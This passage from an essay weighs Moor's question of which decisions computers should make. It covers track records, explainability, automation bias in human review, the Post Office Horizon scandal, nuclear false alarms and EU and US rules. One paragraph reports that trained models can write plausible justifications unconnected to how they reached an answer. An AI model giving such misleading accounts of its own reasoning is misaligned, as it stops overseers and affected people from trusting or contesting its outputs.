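The 1979 paper makes Moor's 1985 worry harder to understand. If a bettor does not have to explain his choices, a bank that has always paid the right interest should not have to show its calculations. The 1985 essay does not address this objection, but a good answer is that a record is strong evidence only when mistakes are frequent enough to count, somebody notices them, and people agree that they are mistakes.

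To be 95 per cent confident from the record alone that a machine fails no more than once in a million decisions, somebody would have to watch it make about three million decisions without a failure. Nobody can compile that record for a system that advises on launching nuclear missiles. Even a long record covers only the situations that have come up. AT&T's switches had run their faulty software for about a month before it failed. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026) gives the example of Tesla's driving software, which slowed cars on the highway because it mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, a situation that a tester would have been unlikely to think of.

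Other mistakes are common, but nobody notices them. The program that steals fractions of a cent has an excellent record as far as the bank's customers can tell, and Volkswagen's diesels passed their laboratory tests for years. A program can also have a misleadingly good record because it is scored on the wrong thing. The health-risk program predicted costs well, but the hospital cared about health.

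When people disagree about what counts as a mistake, Moor would rely on justifications, but these have become less dependable since 1979. MYCIN showed the doctor the rules that had produced its advice. A trained model can write a sensible justification that had little to do with its answer, as the tests with planted hints suggest. Santa Clara University's *Beyond Explainability* describes a failed drug recommendation by Watson, IBM's AI system, which cited a study showing that the drug worked. That failure was obvious, but in general such explanations risk making false outputs look more trustworthy.

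*Justifiability and AI* uses a distinction from the philosophy of action between motivating reasons, which lead someone to do something, and normative reasons, which count in favour of doing it. Moor's word "justifications" covers both. Suppose a professor grades essays at random and then writes excellent comments to support each grade. The comments may be enough for a student who only wants to know whether her B was fair, but they are nearly worthless to a university deciding whether to let him grade next year's essays, because they have no connection with how he chose the grades. Judging competence means predicting future decisions, so it requires motivating reasons or a good track record.

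So the two papers are compatible. In 1979, Moor already accepted that justifications become important even under clear standards if the record is missing or people do not trust it, and he warned that a program that generally performs well may contain hidden bugs. But he treated these cases as exceptions, and they are often normal for banks, missile warnings and trained models.

### Weizenbaum's objection to delegating judgment

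Weizenbaum thought that evidence of competence was irrelevant to some decisions. In a passage that Moor quotes, he accepted that computers could make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, and might get some of them right, but objected that they would make them "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". He thought any intelligence a computer acquired would be alien to human concerns. He called it a "monstrous obscenity" even to ask what a judge knows that people could not tell a computer.

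Moor answered that an outsider may lack information without lacking competence. A visiting doctor may make better medical decisions than anyone in a society without modern medicine, and a computer that never gets an infection may be very good at treating one. He also said Weizenbaum left unclear whether "bases" meant a computer's internal workings or the justifications it could give. If Weizenbaum meant justifications, a computer might conceivably offer detailed legal precedents or a superb theory of justice, and he had not shown that people should reject these.

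This reply counters the claim that computers must be incompetent judges, but Weizenbaum had already granted that they might reach correct decisions. He objected that certain decisions must be made by someone who understands what they mean to the person affected. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers* argues for something similar. On its account, a computer that has never felt pain cannot fully grasp how strong the reason not to torture is, so its decisions differ in kind from a person's, even if they are no worse.

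The argument is more convincing for some decisions than for others. A convicted man may reasonably want his sentence to come from someone who knows what losing ten years would be like and can answer for the decision, whereas a patient with an infection mostly wants the right antibiotic. Weizenbaum grouped psychiatry with the courts, but it probably belongs somewhere in between, since it includes both choosing drugs and understanding people. His "always and necessarily" is also too strong for anyone who thinks a machine might one day have feelings.

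### Can people keep values out of a computer's decisions?

In *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, Deborah Johnson (2025) argues against the prohibition. She claims that people cannot stop computers from choosing human values and goals, because of the nature of values and how they are intertwined with computer decisions.

Ranking the three flights in the earlier example by convenience required a weight for waiting against travelling, which is a priority among the traveller's goals. Moor could reply that the programmer sets the weight and the computer only applies it, and that convenience is hardly a basic value. This would answer the objection for a program like SABRE, but it is a weaker answer for trained models. Where the rules in OpenAI's Model Spec conflicted, no person had settled which should come first, and training had given different models different priorities.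 Some of these conflicts concerned people's safety, which is, or is close to, a basic value on Moor's own list.

Johnson is therefore right if the prohibition means that no computer's decision may settle a priority among values. But Moor's wording prohibits computers from "deciding to change" our ultimate norms. On that reading, people only need to keep the final say over the goals and be able to correct a computer that has the priorities wrong. They can do this, but it is harder than Moor expected, because they first have to find out what the priorities are.

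### Trusting a reliable process

Moor's bettor has a counterpart in reliabilism, a theory of knowledge. According to the philosopher Alvin Goldman, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs, even if the believer does not know how the process works. Goldman compared such a process to an espresso machine. If a good cup came from a reliable machine that is still available, the next cup is more likely to be good than if a bad machine made the first one by luck.

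Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, apply this to computer simulations under the name "computational reliabilism". They accept Humphreys's point that most scientific computing is essentially opaque to people, but argue that a scientist who gets her belief from a reliable simulation is justified even if she cannot follow the steps. They also reject Julian Newman's view that opacity is a symptom of poor software engineering, because good engineers hide details on purpose so that a programmer can work on one part without thinking about the layers underneath.

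They list four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable.

- Verification checks that the program solves its mathematical model correctly, and validation checks the model against the world. The Three Mile Island simulator needed better validation.
- Robustness analysis compares several different models to see whether they all give the same result.
- The history of a technique shows where it has succeeded and failed before.
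- Experts judge whether the assumptions and results are reasonable.

As an example of robustness, Durán and Formanek cite a comparison of two simulations of a flu-like epidemic in Italy, one of individual people and the other of populations connected by travel. The predicted peak times were very close, though the share of people infected was 5 to 10 per cent larger in the population model. This agreement is a good reason to believe the timing, but the researchers gave both simulations the same starting conditions, so it could not have revealed a mistake in those.

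Durán and Formanek's theory is stricter than Goldman's, which does not require anyone to show that a process is reliable. They think a scientist who relies on something such as a verification method must be able to give reasons for trusting it. They admit they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends, but this is not a serious weakness, since all justification has the same problem.

A more serious difficulty arises when a machine's record is poor. Durán and Formanek consider expert knowledge a rather weak basis for judging reliability by itself, because it can be idiosyncratic, but they also say that fields with little data, such as climate science, have to rely on it heavily. So computational reliabilism gives the most support where the record is already good. Trained models add another problem, because if a company replaces its model every few weeks, users have a record of the old model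 and can only assume that it applies to the new one.

Even so, a program needs much more than a high test score to count as reliable under the theory, which Durán and Jongsma later extended to medical AI. Buijsman gives the example of a program that rates people's criminality from photographs. It might do well on a technical test, but it would not count as reliable, because experts know that the structure of a face is not a reliable sign of criminality.

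### Trusting a machine as one trusts an expert

People already rely on reasoning they cannot follow. Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, points out that we leave our homes when meteorologists warn of a hurricane and accept treatment from doctors whose reasoning we could fully understand only by training as doctors. Most writers compare an AI model with an ordinary person, who should be able to explain a decision in a way most people can understand, but Ross thinks a specialist is a better comparison. People want transparency mainly to know whether to trust something, so opaque AI may be ethically acceptable if they can establish its trustworthiness in another way.

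Ross's proposal extends beyond trivial uses. The philosopher Scott Robbins would keep opaque AI out of "morally sensitive" decisions such as sentencing or loans, partly because nobody could be sure that the decisions did not rest on race or sex. Ross extends the concern to anything that can substantially affect people's welfare, including food production, but notes that AI could also do the most good in these areas. Requiring more knowledge of how a model works before using it there would restrict how often we can use it.

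The comparison works well for a program like MYCIN, which doctors could examine on the patient's behalf. It works less well for trained models. Deferring to a doctor is sensible partly because other doctors understand her reasoning and can object to it, but Ross acknowledges that for very complex models there may be no user or developer who understands what each piece of data contributed to a prediction. A patient who trusts such a model can rely only on outside checks, such as its track record.

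Human experts also tend to make mistakes that other experts expect. A tired driver may miss a red light, but she is unlikely to brake because she mistook the moon for a traffic light. Institutions have long practice in catching common human errors, but much less in catching those of trained models.

### Should decision-makers avoid black boxes?

Some philosophers conclude that people who make important decisions should often avoid opaque systems, a claim sometimes called the Explainability Thesis. Alex London opposes it in medicine, where doctors have often used effective treatments without knowing why they worked. He argues that if a hospital chooses a less accurate system because it is easier to explain, some patients' diseases will go undiagnosed. Buijsman replies that an accurate system does not necessarily lead to accurate decisions, because in high-stakes settings a person usually decides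 what to do with its output.

In one experiment, Schemmer and colleagues asked people to judge whether hotel reviews were deceptive, and paid them extra for each correct answer. People working alone were right 55.5 per cent of the time. Others answered first, then saw the answer of an AI system that was right 86 per cent of the time, and could change their minds. They were right 53.9 per cent of the time. When they disagreed with the system, they kept their own answer in 72 per cent of cases, though they would have done far better by copying the system. In other studies people trusted a system too much, a tendency known as automation bias.

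It is less clear that explanations would solve this. Buijsman concedes that the usual explanation tools, such as scores showing which features influenced an output, have produced little or no improvement in experiments. He thinks the tools have failed to explain, since people who used them were no better at predicting what the system would do next. This is plausible, but the case for explanations then rests on a few studies in which researchers designed explanations for a particular task and made the system's answers easier to check.

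The argument from contesting decisions is stronger. Someone who wants to challenge a refused loan needs to know the reasons for it, which is also the idea behind legal rights to an explanation. Even a long record of being right 95 per cent of the time does not settle her complaint, because she may be among the other 5 per cent. The opponents of explainability do have a point about unfairness to groups. Maya Krishnan argues that people can detect discrimination from the pattern of outcomes, and the researchers who studied the health-risk program did not need to look inside it.

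In *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, Cheon treats making algorithms explicable as a prima facie duty, one that holds unless a weightier duty overrides it. That seems about right, though it leaves open how much accuracy it takes to outweigh an explanation. Buijsman tries to avoid choosing between accuracy and explanation by ruling out most systems whose output is nearly the same as the final decision and keeping opaque AI for other jobs. One such system suggests hypotheses and further tests to doctors treating possible sepsis, without indicating whether the patient has it. Another, at a health insurer, approves straightforward claims and passes the rest to employees, who see no AI advice. The doctor and the employee can then explain their decisions without mentioning the AI.

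This works for the person whose claim the insurer rejects, because an employee has read the claim and can give reasons. The sepsis system is more troubling because a doctor, like a travel agent who used SABRE, could give sound reasons for her choice without mentioning how the program had narrowed it. She can explain a diagnosis by the tests she ran, but not why the program never suggested a different test. The AI's influence is then harder to see because the human explanation is complete without it. Buijsman's proposal depends heavily on his assumption that doctors remain skilled at deciding which tests to run.

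### Relying on human judgment

Wood and Rebera focus on the person who decides whether to use the machine. Their main examples are military, and they start from the view that a commander should not use an opaque system unless it clearly improves matters. They define practical judgment as the trained ability to see what matters in a situation without working through rules. A targeting system may correctly identify an enemy soldier but fail to detect that he is bathing, which might make a person hesitate to shoot. They also think that an operator can get to know an opaque system as a handler gets to know an animal, by learning the signs that it is near its limits.

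Wood and Rebera add that judgment is a finite resource, which stress and fatigue use up. A commander who can manage the current threat should manage it herself. If she expects a second front to exhaust her judgment, and she has no spare subordinates or more predictable systems, she should consider handing some tasks, such as intercepting incoming missiles, to an opaque system. They imagine judgment as a meter that runs from 100 down to 0, and argue that a commander who delegated tasks and ends the day well above 0 delegated too much.

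This is useful because it takes into account that both the person and the machine can fail. But the rule about the meter seems mistaken, because an army that expects surprises would want a commander to keep a reserve rather than plan to end the day at 0.

Wood and Rebera also argue that machines cannot have this kind of judgment because nobody can write it down as rules, and that if people could, they would probably have programmed it already. But training on examples does not require anyone to state the rules, so the argument does not rule out a model learning to notice the bathing soldier. Moor would have said that people should test it. The same goes for the commander, since her intuition is opaque too, and others trust it because of her training and record.

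A commander's judgment about herself is the hardest part to test, because when she is tired she has to use her impaired judgment to estimate how impaired it is. Wood and Rebera partly deal with this by giving the decision to her superiors, who are supposed to know her limits and can take the choice away from her.

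## Setting rules for when people may rely on a machine

Moor ended his 1985 essay by calling for rules on when to trust computer operations that people cannot see. England and Wales already had such a rule for the courts, which Parliament passed in 1984 and repealed in 1999.

### Computer evidence in English courts

The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that, under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a computer document could not be evidence of any fact stated in it unless two conditions were shown to be met. There had to be no reasonable grounds for thinking the document inaccurate because of improper use of the computer. The computer also had to have been working properly at the time, or any faults had to have left the document unaffected.

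Some prosecutors found this rule a nuisance. In 1995 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, asked for views on changing it. The Post Office, which could prosecute people without going through the police or the Crown Prosecution Service, replied that the rule was "somewhat onerous from a prosecution viewpoint", according to Computer Weekly's *Court rule that fuelled Post Office's prosecution rampage*. It wanted courts to presume that the machine was in working order and leave the defence to argue otherwise. The Law Commission recommended repeal in 1997. Since 2000 the courts have presumed that a computer was operating correctly under common law, which is made by judges rather than Parliament.

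A defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that the software may not have been working correctly, and the prosecution then has to prove that it was. The presumption is a reasonable default for many cases, since few people would want an expert to testify about the camera at every speeding trial. But it is fair only if the defendant has some way of finding a fault in the software.

The Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches in 1999. Subpostmasters, who ran the branches, started to see shortfalls in their accounts that they could not explain. The Post Office demanded the money and prosecuted many of them for theft or fraud. According to Lloyd's *Post Office scandal*, around 1,000 people were wrongly prosecuted, and some went to prison or killed themselves. The Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence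 law* reports more than 700 wrongful convictions of subpostmasters.

A subpostmaster who blamed the computer usually had no evidence to show the court. She could see that the total was wrong but not why. The evidence that might have helped her was in Fujitsu's program and in the records of similar errors at other branches. The Post Office knew about some of those errors and did not disclose them. The lawyer Paul Marshall, whose argument the Solicitors Journal reports, traces the problem to two assumptions by the Law Commission: that the operator can see most computer errors, and that the operator's own input causes most of them. If both were true, the presumption that the computer was working properly would do little harm, because a subpostmaster would know what had gone wrong. Moor assumed the opposite when he wrote that people are only dimly aware of what happens between input and output.

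A computer's output can also be right nearly all the time and still be poor evidence against the people prosecutors charge. Suppose that each year, among 10,000 branches, theft causes a large shortfall in ten and a bug causes a false one in another ten. The accounts are then right for 9,990 branches, but half of the people with a shortfall are innocent. Prosecutors deal only with the branches that have shortfalls, so the system's overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether a shortfall is real.

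The rise in convictions after the Post Office introduced Horizon should have made somebody suspicious. Courts had convicted an average of six subpostmasters and staff a year in the seven years before Horizon, according to Computer Weekly. Over about 15 years with Horizon, they convicted more than 700, or nearly 50 a year. The Post Office could have thought that Horizon was exposing thefts that paper accounts had missed, as a good system would have. But errors in Horizon could also have caused the rise, so someone needed to investigate shortfalls without relying on Horizon.

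In December 2019 the High Court judge Peter Fraser concluded that errors in Horizon could have caused apparent shortfalls, according to Computer Weekly's *The cause of the Post Office Horizon scandal?* Appeals followed, and in 2024 Parliament passed a law quashing hundreds of convictions. A public inquiry led by the retired judge Wyn Williams published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. He found that Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known that the original Horizon could make errors, while the organisation kept up the fiction that its data were always accurate. He also reported that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal. By 30 September 2026 more than 14,000 claimants had received about £1.73 billion, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters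 affected by Post Office scandals*.

Horizon's bugs belong with the faults Moor listed under invisible programming values, since nobody put them there on purpose, although people later deliberately concealed what they knew about them. Section 69 covered computers that were not working properly and improper use of a computer, which includes at least some invisible abuse. It did not cover invisible values, because a program like SABRE was working exactly as its owner wanted. The presumption that replaced section 69 gives no protection against malfunction, abuse or invisible values.

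### Would the old rule have helped?

The Post Office's earlier accounting software, Capture, is a reason to doubt that restoring section 69 would be enough. Some branches used Capture between 1992 and 2000, mostly while section 69 was in force, and Lloyd reports that in 2024 the consultancy Kroll found it was probably faulty too. The Criminal Cases Review Commission, which investigates possible miscarriages of justice, has sent two convictions connected with Capture to the Court of Appeal. The Post Office is opposing the appeals. Its chairman, quoted by Flinders in *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'*, says it is unclear how far those prosecutions relied on Capture and that there seems to be other evidence. If the Commission is right that the convictions are unsafe, section 69 was not a sufficient safeguard.

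Section 69 was weaker in practice than it looked. In 1993 the House of Lords, then the highest court, accepted a store detective's evidence that a shop's computerised tills were working properly. Her familiarity with the tills would not have enabled her to find a hidden bug. A Post Office manager could have vouched for Horizon in the same way and in good faith.

The Ministry of Justice asked for views on reform in January 2025. It wanted any new rule to cover evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, and to leave out what a device merely records, such as text messages, photographs and breathalyser readouts. Breathalysers are an odd inclusion in the second group, because they calculate a level of alcohol from a sensor's reading, which is closer to what Horizon does than to taking a photograph. The ministry may have left them out of the rule for practical reasons, since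 it was worried about offences that produce large numbers of prosecutions.

Lawal, Paul and colleagues (2025), in *PROBabLE Futures Submission in response to Call for Evidence*, proposed three levels of legal scrutiny, depending on how complex and how transparent a system is. This seems a better way to divide the cases, because the level of scrutiny would reflect how hard it would be for a defendant to find a fault. A well-tested type of breathalyser would probably still get light scrutiny.

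In January 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, proposed an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill that would have reinstated section 69, according to a UK Parliament list of amendments. By March she had a milder version, printed in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). It would end the presumption, and courts could admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if the court thought that nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. The legal charity JUSTICE had briefed Parliament in favour of such requirements, and its *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026) gave the arrival of AI and deepfakes in criminal cases as a further reason.

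Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment on 10 March because the minister preferred to change the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts run their cases. Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative who had long campaigned for the subpostmasters, cited the minister's own research to argue that she was too cautious. The minister had written to him that France requires digital evidence to be shown to be reliable and unaltered, that German systems must meet formal test protocols, and that India has a strict statutory process for authentication. He observed that these countries' criminal courts were still functioning.

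Peers also objected that new rules would leave the presumption in place, and asked what would happen in civil courts. The Post Office used those courts as well as prosecuting. Lee Castleton, a subpostmaster, went bankrupt after fighting it in a civil case, and no change to criminal procedure would have helped him.

On 1 May 2026 the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee considered proposals on computer evidence that is partly hearsay, meaning that it repeats what somebody entered. Its *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) record that members discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer was working correctly. They approved draft changes for ministers to discuss with the peers. But the committee's next amendments, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), did not change the part on hearsay. When most of these took effect on 5 October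 2026, the presumption was still in place, almost seven years after Fraser's judgment.

The committee's worry is a fair objection to section 69 but a weak one to the March amendment, which would have required proof only when somebody made a reasonable challenge. The harder problem is how a defendant gets enough information to make that challenge. A duty to hand over the list of known errors might have helped the subpostmasters more than any rule about the burden of proof.

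That will become harder as AI helps to decide what the defence sees. The police must identify and describe material that may be relevant to a case. The Home Office's *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms* announced in July 2026 that the government would legislate to let the police use AI for this. It says an average fraud case has more than four million documents. The government plans to pilot automatic summaries and extend them to all forces in 2027. If the software misses the one email that mentions a bug, a defendant may never learn that there was something to challenge. A tired officer could miss it too, and nobody reads four million documents carefully, so refusing to use the software is not obviously safer. But the courts will need a way to check what it missed, such as having people read a random sample of the documents it rejected.

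### False alarms and launch on warning

Moor asked what policy people should have on trusting computers in decisions about launching nuclear weapons. He did not mention that American warning computers had falsely reported attacks twice in the previous six years.

On 9 November 1979, screens at several American command posts showed a large Soviet missile attack because someone had run a test scenario that got into the live warning system. Officers contacted the radar stations and checked the satellites, and found that neither had detected any missiles. Within minutes they decided that the warning was false, but fighters had already taken off.

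On 3 June 1980, screens at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, showed two incoming missiles and then 200. Bomber crews started their engines. The officers again found that the sensors had detected nothing, and the numbers on different screens did not match. The false warning came back three days later. Investigators traced it to a faulty computer chip, usually said to have cost 46 cents, in the equipment that sent messages to the command posts. That equipment continually tested the line by sending messages that reported zero missiles, and the chip had been replacing some of the zeros with twos.

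In both cases the fault lay somewhere between the sensors and the screens, so the officers could bypass it by getting the sensor readings another way. This would not have worked if the screens had been their only source of information, or if the sensors had been wrong.

On 5 October 1960, as Thompson recounts in *There Will Always Be Another Moonrise*, a new radar station at Thule, Greenland, mistook echoes from the rising moon for a missile attack on the United States. The Canadian air marshal in command took 15 to 20 minutes to establish that the warning was false. In a well-known version of the story, he asked where the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was, and learned that he was in New York. Khrushchev's location was good evidence about whether an attack was likely, but no engineer would have thought to feed that information into a radar system.

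Henry Thompson (1985), in *Empowering Automatic Decision-Making Systems*, used such cases to argue that nobody should ever let a computer launch missiles on warning. Thompson, an AI researcher at the University of Edinburgh, published the paper in the same year as Moor's essay. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. People let a system act without supervision only when they have some way of establishing that it is competent.
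2. They cannot test a launch system in real conditions, because they cannot stage a real attack and could not tolerate a wrong answer.
3. They can test it in a simulation, but whoever writes the simulation uses the same description of the world as the system's designers did. If the designers forgot the moon, the simulation has no moon in it either.
4. Proving that the software meets its specification does not help, because the specification is where the omission is.
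5. So they have no way of establishing that the system is competent.

The simulator at Three Mile Island illustrates the third step, since the examiners there shared the assumptions behind the training. Thompson did not object to automation in general. Nobody minds a thermostat acting alone, because temperature is almost always the only thing that matters and a mistake does little harm. He also accepted automatic control of a power grid, although a blackout had spread across the north-eastern United States in 1965 while the control systems worked exactly as specified. A power cut does limited harm and engineers can correct the specification afterwards, whereas after a mistaken launch there may be nobody left to correct it.

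Thompson was writing about programs that follow rules, but the third step also applies to a trained model, even though such a model might seem not to depend on its designers to think of everything. The model needs examples, and there are none of a real nuclear attack, so developers would have to invent them.

A better objection is that nobody can test people in real conditions either. Thompson partly accepted this. He noted that those who train doctors, pilots and judges mostly assume that candidates will notice when something unusual matters, and never test it directly. He thought this assumption reasonable because people have shown the ability in ordinary life. The air marshal's question about Khrushchev supports him, but it is only one case, and another officer might not have asked it.

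Moor's dilemma is hardest here because, as he pointed out, people without computers might make even worse launch decisions. Thompson responded in a footnote that he doubted any system, whether human, machine or a mixture of the two, could rationally decide within eight minutes whether to launch. Eight minutes was the flying time of the medium-range missiles that NATO and the Warsaw Pact had recently installed in Europe. The check in 1960 took about twice as long. If Thompson was right, countries should avoid having to decide that quickly, which in practice means having enough weapons that would survive an attack, such as those on submarines. That is a good answer for countries that have such weapons, but a country whose missiles would all be destroyed on the ground still faces Moor's dilemma.

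Governments have since made non-binding promises about human control. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France said they would keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that human beings should keep control over the decision to use them. The 2022 wording is stronger because it also covers the actions that inform the decision. A president who orders a launch after reading an AI system's summary of the radar data has made the decision, but with little information to base it on. Thompson had warned that if a person only pushes a button when a light comes on, "no useful supervision has been accomplished". The officers of 1979 and 1980 had other sensors and a few minutes to consult them, and a promise of human control is worth much less without both.

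### Testing the human reviewer

Outside the armed forces, the most common rule about relying on machines is that a person must review the output. Whether this helps depends on how many mistakes the reviewer corrects and how many she introduces. Suppose a program decides 2,000 cases and gets 100 of them, or 5 per cent, wrong. A reviewer catches half of the mistakes but also overturns 3 per cent of the 1,900 correct decisions, adding 57 new mistakes. There are now 107 wrong decisions, seven more than without the review. The more accurate the program is, the more careful a reviewer has to be to improve on it. If the program were wrong only 1 per cent of the time, the same reviewer would increase the number of mistakes from 20 to about 69.

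In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali, Khawaja and colleagues (2025) tested how wrong advice affects doctors' diagnoses. They randomly divided 44 doctors in Pakistan into two equal groups and gave them six written cases to diagnose. One group could consult correct recommendations from a language model, while the other could consult recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Average scores were 84.9 per cent with the correct advice and 73.3 per cent with the flawed advice, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment.

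The errors affected only half of the cases. If both groups did equally well on the other half, the loss on the faulty cases was about twice the average loss. All the doctors had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. The trial had no untrained group, so whether the course helped is unknown, but it did not fully protect them from the errors. Each group had only 22 people, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. The doctors also knew that the cases were not real patients, which could have made them less careful or more suspicious.

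An earlier and larger trial, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey, Shepard and colleagues, 2023), tested whether explanations help. It asked 457 American clinicians to work out why patients in written cases had acute respiratory failure. Without help, they were right 73 per cent of the time. When they saw predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased, their accuracy fell by 11.3 points. Adding images that highlighted the parts of the X-ray the model had relied on reduced the fall to 9.1 points, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. The images might have revealed that the model was relying on the wrong part of the X-ray, but only to clinicians who were already wondering about that.

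In an office, whether people correct a machine's mistakes may depend as much on the work involved as on their ability to see them. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman, Kern and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions from an AI system. Those who had to supply a correction whenever they flagged an error were more likely to accept wrong suggestions. Paying people for good performance had no consistent effect. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it. Many real review jobs resemble the condition that required corrections, since approving takes one click and disagreeing means writing a report.

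A hospital could have its doctors record a diagnosis before they see the machine's, so that they can compare the two. In the experiment on hotel reviews, however, people who answered first mostly ignored a system that was far better than they were. Having doctors answer first is probably best for tasks where people are as good as the machine and make different mistakes. For other tasks, a manager can test whether review works as the researchers did, by occasionally inserting a wrong answer to see whether anyone notices.

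### What people can demand in Europe

European data protection law deals mainly with the people affected by a decision. The General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision made by a machine alone if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, for example where a contract requires such a decision, but even then people can usually ask for human intervention and contest the outcome. They can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved".

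It was unclear how much information that meant until 27 February 2025, when the Court of Justice of the European Union decided a case about the credit assessment company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing ten euros a month because an automated assessment found her credit insufficient. The court held that the company responsible for the assessment must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her personal data, in a form she can understand. A complicated formula is not enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

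Suppose, to invent an example, that the company replies that she would have got the contract if she had lived at her present address for three years instead of one. Unlike a language model's account of its own reasoning, this claim can be tested by anyone with access to the program, by changing that one entry and running the program again. She also learns of a value judgment she can dispute, that people who move often are a worse risk, but not why the company thinks so.

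Companies had often refused to explain such decisions, saying their methods were trade secrets. The court ruled that a company which claims this must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the secret against the person's rights. The ruling helps reveal invisible programming values quite well, and it makes invisible abuse harder to hide behind secrecy. It deals with invisible complex calculation only by letting a company describe how the result behaves without showing the steps.

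The weak point of this right is that it applies only if the machine made the decision alone. A company might therefore be tempted to avoid it by adding an employee who approves whatever the program recommends. The Court of Justice limited this tactic in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score. But someone still has to show how heavily the lender relied on it, and the experiments suggest that even the lender's employee may not know.

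The EU's AI Act instead gives people affected by a significant adverse decision the right to a clear explanation if the decision involved a use on its high-risk list, such as hiring or credit scoring. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions that a person made with the system's help. The Act also requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, and the overseers must be able to stay aware of automation bias. The Pakistani doctors had been taught to be critical of AI and still lost accuracy, so awareness is unlikely to be enough.

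Most of this will not apply for some time. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reported that an amending law had moved them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules. The right to an explanation covers only systems on the high-risk list, so it will probably be of little use before the end of 2027. Until then, a rejected applicant mostly has to rely on data protection law.

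### Notices and audits in the United States

American states have been making their own rules. Since 1 January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in hiring, promotion and similar decisions if the effect is to discriminate against protected groups, even unintentionally. Employers must also tell workers that they are using AI for these decisions. Like the 1984 rule on airline displays, the law is aimed at values inside a program, but the test is the outcome, which an employer can check by counting the people rejected, without understanding the trained model.

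California's privacy regulations, also in force since the start of 2026, contain a useful definition of human review. From January 2027, businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions, such as those about jobs, loans or housing, must give people notice, explain the technology's logic on request and in many cases let them opt out. These duties don't apply if a human reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. This definition applies a test of competence to the reviewer, much like the one Moor applied to the machine in 1979. The regulations also require some businesses to carry out cybersecurity audits, with the first due in 2028, and these are the requirement most likely to uncover invisible abuse.

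New York City's experience suggests that the effect of audit rules depends heavily on who decides when they apply. Since 2023 the city has required employers that use an automated hiring tool to have an independent auditor compare how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races, and to publish a summary. The law sets no score that a tool must reach. It applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers, where they found 18 audit reports. The other employers may have had no such tool, decided that theirs did not count, or ignored the law, and a job applicant could not tell which from their websites.
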